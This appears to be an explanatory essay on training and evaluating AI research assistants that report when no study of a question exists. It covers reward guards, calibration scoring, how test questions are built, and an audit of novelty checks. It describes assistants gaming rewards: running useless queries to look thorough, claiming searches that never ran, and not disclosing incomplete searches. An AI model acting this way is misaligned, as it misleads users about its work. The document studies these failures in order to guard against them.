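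| Search | Count how many hidden known studies the queries retrieve | Running hundreds of useless queries to look thorough | Give no points for the number of queries |
| Description of the search | Compare it with the tool's log | Claiming searches that never ran | Let software write this part from the log |
| Nearest studies | Check that each exists and differs from the question as described | Listing every paper retrieved | Deduct points for irrelevant papers |
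| Places not searched | Compare them with a list of likely sources | Listing every database in the world | Count only places likely to hold such a study |

Two of the guards have precedents. AWA-RL's training also rewards citations that support the answer, and Zhang and colleagues deduct points for irrelevant ones so that the model doesn't cite everything it has read. Having software write the description of the search resembles Zyskind's rebuilt answer, which puts the model's separate judgement into a fixed template.

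The earlier formula still applies to the verdict. If a right verdict earns 1 point, a false one loses 3 and no verdict earns 0, the model should write "probably nobody has studied this" only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Otherwise it can describe the search and leave the verdict to the user.

The points for the other parts should not depend on the verdict. Suppose they add up to 4, and the model loses them all if its verdict is false. Withholding a verdict guarantees 4 points, so giving one raises the expected score only if the model is more than 87.5 per cent confident. If the model keeps the 4 points either way, the threshold stays at 75 per cent. Yang and colleagues use the same principle in EchoSpec, which gives a bonus for retrieving the main evidence whatever the model answers. The bonus made little difference in their main runs.

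Training should separately score the model's stated probability that a study exists. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a *Brier score* to the usual reward for right answers. It subtracts the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If a model puts the chance of a trial at 10 per cent, the penalty is 0.01 if there is none and 0.81 if there is one. On average, the penalty is smallest when the model states its actual estimate.

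A model can still score fairly well without judging the quality of its search. If half of the training questions are unstudied, it can answer "50 per cent" every time and lose only 0.25 per question. It may also keep assuming that half of all questions are unstudied when real users ask mostly about well-studied subjects. Trainers could guard against both problems by varying the proportion of unstudied questions and telling the model the current proportion each time, so that it has to combine that figure with the quality of its search.

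The hardest problem is that trainers may label a question "unstudied" when a study exists. Google's study of the Erdős problems found published solutions to problems that experts had marked as open. Training with such false labels penalizes a model for finding the overlooked study, and after many such questions the model would learn to stop looking. Trainers can limit the damage by having a person read any study the model cites for a question labeled "unstudied" before they apply the penalty.

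## How to test whether a model's reports of absence are right

False "unstudied" labels do as much harm in a test as in training, and they are hard to avoid. To check an assistant's reports that no study exists, testers need some questions that nobody has studied. They have to identify those questions by searching for studies and finding none, and their searches can fail in the same ways as the assistant's. A "studied" label is easier to verify, because a single paper that answers the question proves it.

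Questions that researchers call open aren't enough to test whether a model's reports of absence are right. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gathered 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions from papers, trial registers and official research agendas. When a model judged their status only from how the sources described them, it labelled none as answered or unknown. When it had to judge from follow-up evidence it had retrieved, the status changed for 56.5 per cent of a sample of 200. A question can also remain unsolved even though dozens of inconclusive studies have addressed it.

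### Where unstudied questions can come from

| Source of the question | What the testers control | How the "unstudied" label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A closed index, after deleting the papers that answer it | What the index contains | Another document in the index has the answer |
| A new paper, which the testers hide from the search | Whether the model could have seen the paper in training | An earlier study exists, and the authors and reviewers missed it |
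| A studied question with one or two parts changed | How close the nearest study is | Somebody has studied the changed question too |
| An invented drug, disease or event | The name, which appears nowhere | The thing exists under another name |
| An empty review | The criteria and the date of the search | The reviewers missed a study, or one has appeared since |

Deleting the passages that answer a question gives the most reliable labels, provided that the answer doesn't remain elsewhere in the index. Chandradevan and colleagues kept a question only if the full index could return the passages that answered it and if, after the deletion, none of the top 50 results contained the answer. Their tool also refilled the list of results each time, because a short list would have revealed that passages were missing.

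Fischer and colleagues ran a paired test of Munin, their assistant for research groups. They asked it 50 questions, once with the 49 source papers in its collection and again with them deleted. They switched off web access, since the deleted papers were still online, and confirmed before every run that the papers were present in one copy of the collection and absent from the other. Even so, they at first failed to delete the papers from an index of short passages that they had added after designing the test.

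Asking the same questions with and without the source papers separates justified refusals from general caution. Munin running on Qwen3.8-27B declined 92 per cent of the questions with the papers removed, which is less impressive given that it also declined 42 per cent with them present. Of the 27 questions it answered correctly with the papers present, it declined 24 once the paper was removed, still answered two correctly and got one wrong.

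Deleting a study from the collection can't test whether an assistant is right to conclude that no such study exists, because the deleted study does exist. An assistant that finds nothing should therefore say "I found none in this collection" rather than "nobody has studied this", which would be false. Deletion also does little to test models that answer from memory, as the strongest ones in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment did.

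Questions from new papers avoid the memory problem. For the 40 conference questions described earlier, Zyskind chose highly rated papers with no public version before July 2026, removed any names the authors had coined, and limited the search to papers available before the submission deadline. Older papers would not have worked. When he gave current models research ideas from 2022 and 2023 submissions, they said that 58 per cent of the ideas reviewers had rated most novel had already been studied, compared with 28 per cent of those rated least novel. This is probably because the models remembered the papers. A separate check found signs that they recognised 72 per cent of the most novel ideas and 33 per cent of the least novel. Questions from new papers also become unusable over time, because the next generation of models may train on those papers.

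Zyskind made his changed questions by altering the task, method, outcome or study design in 108 published ones. He kept a question only if searches found no paper that answered it. These questions are good for testing whether an assistant mistakes a similar paper for an answer, because the testers know which paper it is likely to choose. But the changes can produce a question that nobody would ask, and models handle implausible questions better than plausible ones.

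Invented things are the easiest source of test questions. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones and kept those with no exact match in 3.4 billion documents. One was "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, and doctors have reported skin damage from it under other names, so an assistant that found those reports would be right to mention them. The wording of the question also affects the score. Six small models treated the inventions as real 16 per cent of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33 per cent when asked what they meant. An assistant with a search tool can often answer these questions by looking up the name, so they test fabrication more than searching.

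Empty reviews, which are systematic reviews that found no eligible studies, supply test questions that people wanted answered. A review can be empty because its criteria were narrow, so the test question has to include those criteria. Testers can use a later update of the review to check the label "no studies exist". The label was wrong from the start if the update finds an eligible trial published before the first search, but if the trial is newer, the label was right at the time and is now out of date.

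Updates come too slowly to check most labels, though. According to *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, only 43 per cent of 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010 had been updated with a new search by June 2017. Nobody reliably knows how long empty reviews stay empty, because Yaffe and colleagues counted only those still empty on one day in 2010.

### An audit of novelty checks

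Many AI research systems include a novelty check to determine whether a generated idea is already in the literature. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing checks and one of their own on 1,060 research proposals.

| Proposals | Number | How the team made them | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised papers | 400 | A model rewrote 100 new machine-learning papers as proposals, each in four increasingly different forms | Reject, if the original is among the reference papers |
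| Later-realised ideas | 400 | A model generated ideas, and later papers carried out at least one contribution of each | Accept |
| Disputed papers | 160 | A model rewrote conference submissions whose reviewers had said that earlier work already made one of the contributions | Name the earlier work |
| Hybrids | 100 | A model added one known contribution to a later-realised idea | Accept, and name the source of the addition |

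Each check received a proposal and a fixed pool of reference papers. For the disguised papers, the pool held the original and up to 19 similar papers, and the team ran every check again with the original removed. The main results exclude 20 of the 400 disguises because their pools contained only the original. The first two columns of figures in the next table come from these runs. The last column gives false alarms, which are ideas that were later realised but that the check rejected.

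| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Rejected with the original removed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| ARC | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov, the team's own | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

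Most of the existing checks that caught old work also rejected much new work. Si and colleagues' filter caught every disguised paper but rejected nearly everything else. The two checks with no false alarms caught little or nothing. CoI-Agent is a clear exception, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. ScholarEval's zeros partly reflect the threshold Liu and colleagues chose, since the original ScholarEval has none. At its best threshold, it caught 359 of the 380 disguises with 29.5 per cent false alarms.

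ClaimNov works claim by claim:

1. A small model extracts one to four claims from the proposal, each about a problem, a method, a resource or a result.
2. Software finds the most similar claims of the same type in the reference papers.
3. The small model rates how fully each of these covers the proposal's claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage).
4. A stronger model reads the claims, matches and ratings, and decides whether any single paper does substantially what the proposal describes.

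When the stronger model read the eight nearest abstracts instead of this analysis, it caught slightly more disguises (98 per cent), but its false-alarm rate rose from 1.5 to 11.8 per cent.

ClaimNov also combines the ratings into a novelty score, which is less suitable for a report of absence. It converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1, then takes a weighted average in which the best match has weight 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on. If one paper fully covers a claim and nine others are unrelated, the average is only about 0.5, even though the one paper is enough to show that somebody has done the work. The highest rating therefore matters more than the average.

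ClaimNov's advantage over CoI-Agent on whole proposals is small. Many of the test ideas came from the same few papers, and once Liu and colleagues allowed for this, the difference between the two checks was not statistically significant. ClaimNov did better on the hybrids, accepting 91 of the 100, while CoI-Agent accepted 76. But it ranked the source of the borrowed contribution first in only 25 of the hybrids, while an ordinary keyword ranking did so in 74. An assistant that has to name the nearest study might do better to use the keyword ranking for that part of the report.

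### Small pools and doubtful labels

ClaimNov's 97 per cent detection rate applies when the original is in a pool of at most 20 papers. When the team enlarged the pools to about 200 for 40 of the source papers, the number of disguises caught fell from 154 to 141 out of 160, and from 35 to 28 out of 40 for the hardest disguises. A real search also has to retrieve the paper from millions of others. If it does so 65 per cent of the time and the check recognises 97 per cent of the papers retrieved, the whole system catches 63 per cent.

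The accuracy of the labels is a bigger worry. A single model, Claude Opus 4.6, decided which ideas were "later-realised" after comparing each with the eight nearest earlier papers. People then checked 45 of these ideas against 20 abstracts each and confirmed 28 as new. The sample deliberately included doubtful cases. After weighting for that, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of the 400 labels were right. GPT-5 had confirmed 76 per cent when it labelled the same ideas.

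A low rejection rate is not necessarily good if many of the supposedly new ideas had already been done. ClaimNov rejected two of the 28 ideas that people confirmed as new and none of the 17 that they judged already done. In a separate group of 15 generated ideas that a model had matched to an earlier paper, people agreed that nine had been done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of those nine. The judge that read only abstracts rejected seven of them, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that people considered new.

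These samples are tiny, and only one person judged each idea, but they suggest that ClaimNov is much better at recognising a disguised paper than at noticing that an independent idea repeats a paper. The second ability is the one that matters here, because a researcher who asks an assistant about standing desks is asking their own question, not disguising a paper.

Other experiments give more reasons not to let models write the answer key. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, asked six models which of two ideas was more novel. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Where the verdict changed, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that models rated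 machine-written research questions as highly novel, while experts preferred the questions from real papers.

Labels taken from human reviewers still need to be checked. Liu and colleagues had people examine 100 of the disputes that a model had extracted from conference reviews. A majority agreed in only 40 cases that the reviewer was disputing novelty and that the model had identified the right earlier paper.

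### Scoring studied and unstudied questions separately

An assistant that reports "none" for every question would score 90 per cent on a test in which 90 per cent of the questions are unstudied. Testers can prevent this by calculating two rates:

- *u*, the share of unstudied questions for which the assistant reports that no study exists
- *f*, the share of studied questions for which it reports the same

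A useful summary is u − f, which is 1 for a perfect assistant and 0 for one that always says "none", always refuses or always claims that a study exists. Since those three behaviours harm users in different ways, the full results should show how often each occurred.

| Response | On a studied question | On an unstudied question |
|---|---|---|
| Names a study as the answer | Correct only if that study answers the question | Wrong, either an invention or a near match |
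| Reports that none exists | Wrong, and the most harmful error | Correct |
| Gives no verdict | A missed study | A missed chance to report the gap |

A response that doesn't say whether studies exist can still earn credit for describing the search accurately. Such a response is sometimes the best one available, for instance when the search tool has failed.

Neither rate shows how far a user can trust a report of "none". That also depends on *b*, the share of users' questions that nobody has studied:

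P(no study exists, given that the assistant reports none) = bu / [bu + (1 − b)f]

Suppose the assistant reports "none" for 90 per cent of unstudied questions (u) and 10 per cent of studied ones (f). If half of 1,000 questions are unstudied, it reports "none" for 450 unstudied and 50 studied questions, so 90 per cent of those reports are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 are unstudied, it reports "none" for 90 unstudied and 90 studied questions, so only half of those reports are right.

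| Share of questions that are unstudied | How often "none" is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 16% |

If a tenth of users' questions are unstudied, and the assistant correctly answers "none" to 90 per cent of those (u), then f, the share of studied questions to which it wrongly answers "none", must fall to about 1.1 per cent for its "none" answers to be right 90 per cent of the time. Reducing f therefore helps much more than raising u, which could at best go from 90 to 100 per cent.

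The same arithmetic applies to ClaimNov. If a tenth of proposals are new, about 76 per cent of the proposals it accepts are new at the error rates for small pools. For the larger pools, the figure is 48 per cent, assuming the same false-alarm rate.

### Checking the probability, the search and the near matches

When an assistant reports that no studies exist, it may also give a probability that one does. Testers can check its *calibration*, meaning whether the probabilities it gives match how often studies turn out to exist. If the assistant says "about 10 per cent" for 40 questions, studies should turn out to exist for about four of them. Chance could easily produce anything from one to eight, so a small test will detect only gross overconfidence. If the assistant normally gives a range, testers should also ask for a single best estimate.

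Calibration also depends on the share of questions that have been studied. Suppose that half of the questions in a test have been studied, and an assistant correctly puts the probability that a study exists at 10 per cent after a search. If nine in ten of its users' questions have been studied, the odds that a study exists are nine times as high, and the assistant should say "50 per cent" after the same search result. As in training, testers can tell the assistant the share, or they can adjust its probabilities before scoring them.

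When testers compare the description of the search with the tool's log, they should count omissions as well as false statements, because the Codex agents tested by Zhang and colleagues rarely disclosed that their searches were incomplete. Some of these checks are easy to automate. Munin flags any cited paper that does not appear in its tools' results, and Jeong's marking scheme can deduct points for a false claim that the tools returned nothing.

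The log has to be complete. Fischer and colleagues' early logs left out the passages that some of Munin's tools had returned, so a real improvement in how well Munin's answers matched their sources showed up only when they repeated the runs with full logs. Testers can catch such gaps by first running a few scripted searches and checking that every step appears in the log.

Zyskind's method is a good way to test claims about near matches. One grader reads the assistant's answer and records how well a paper addresses the question according to that answer, from 0 for unrelated to 4 for a full answer. A second grader, who hasn't seen the answer, rates the paper itself on the same scale. The claim is wrong if the first rating is 3 or 4 and the second is 2 or less. Testers can also check whether the assistant missed an important near match. This is easiest with changed questions, because the testers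 already know the original paper.

In Jeong's tests, over 99 per cent of the citations led to real records, but a model judged that 15.9 per cent of those records did not support the claim. A different model put the figure at 10.6 per cent, so people should check at least a sample of these judgements. Writing the marking criteria for each question before grading starts also helps. When Jeong replaced general ratings with a fixed checklist for each question, the correlation between two model judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82.

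### A test with 200 questions

A research group could build a reasonable first test from 100 studied and 100 unstudied questions. The two sets should resemble each other, or an assistant could guess from a question's style whether it has been studied.

| Source | Unstudied questions | Studied questions |
|---|---|---|
| 80 papers published after the models' training | 40, with the paper hidden from the search | 40, with the paper left in place |
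| 40 older published questions | 40, with one or two parts changed | The 40 originals |
| 40 systematic reviews | 20 from empty reviews updated in the past year | 20 from reviews that found one or two studies |

The testers should choose at random which of the new papers to hide, so that the two groups differ only in whether the paper is available. They also need to block copies of the hidden papers, as well as conference programmes and later papers that describe the results, and then check the logs for leaks. As in a known-item test, some answers should be easy to miss, perhaps the answers to half of the 40 original questions. The design leaves out questions about invented things because looking up a name is too easy.

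Before the test, the group should write down what would count as a study of each question. Every assistant then gets the same request, in a new session and with the same search tools: "Which published studies, if any, have examined this question?" Repeating 40 of the questions with different wording would show whether the verdicts are as unstable as those Sternlicht and colleagues observed.

Two people grade each answer without knowing which assistant wrote it or whether the question is labelled studied or unstudied, and a third settles disagreements. A grader who knew that a question was labelled unstudied might dismiss a paper that answers it.

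Other people, who haven't seen the assistants' answers, then search for studies of all 100 "unstudied" questions. They should use a different index and their own queries. Searching all 100 takes more work than checking only the questions for which an assistant claimed to have found a study, but it can also catch false labels that every assistant agreed with. Without that search, the test would mark the assistants right even though they had all missed a study.

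Testers can measure how good this second search is by mixing in 30 studied questions without telling the searchers which they are. Suppose the searchers find answers to 24 of the 30, or 80 per cent, and to four of the 100 questions labelled "unstudied". If they also catch 80 per cent of the false labels, about five of the 100 labels were false and about one of those remains undetected. The Erdős searches did not include this measurement of *d*, the chance of discovering a false label.

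The planted questions must be as hard as the real questions that searches miss. Jeong's audit found none of the 657 hardest questions resolved. It caught all 34 planted items in a check, but its recall on real resolved questions is still unknown. A second search can also fail on the same questions as the first, as when all three of Pan and colleagues' agents missed every known paper on 20 questions. If five of the 100 questions labelled unstudied had in fact been studied, a perfect assistant would score 95 per cent on that half of the test, and one that always says "none" would score 100. Small differences between high scores would then not show which assistant is better.

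With 100 questions in each half, the results would be fairly rough. If an assistant correctly reports "none" for 90 of the unstudied questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 82 to 95 per cent. If it wrongly reports "none" for 10 of the studied questions, the interval is 5 to 18 per cent. If one-tenth of users' questions are unstudied, "none" would then be right between 36 and 64 per cent of the time. Each row of the table contains even fewer questions, so comparing rows could reveal only large differences.

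Comparing two assistants on the same questions is more efficient, because only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. If they differ on 20 questions, one must be right on at least 15 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

If the group can add more questions, it should add studied ones first. They are easier to label, and the rate of false "none" reports matters most when few of the users' questions are unstudied. Even if the assistant made no such error on 100 studied questions, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below the 1.1 per cent calculated earlier would take about 270 studied questions with no false "none" reports.
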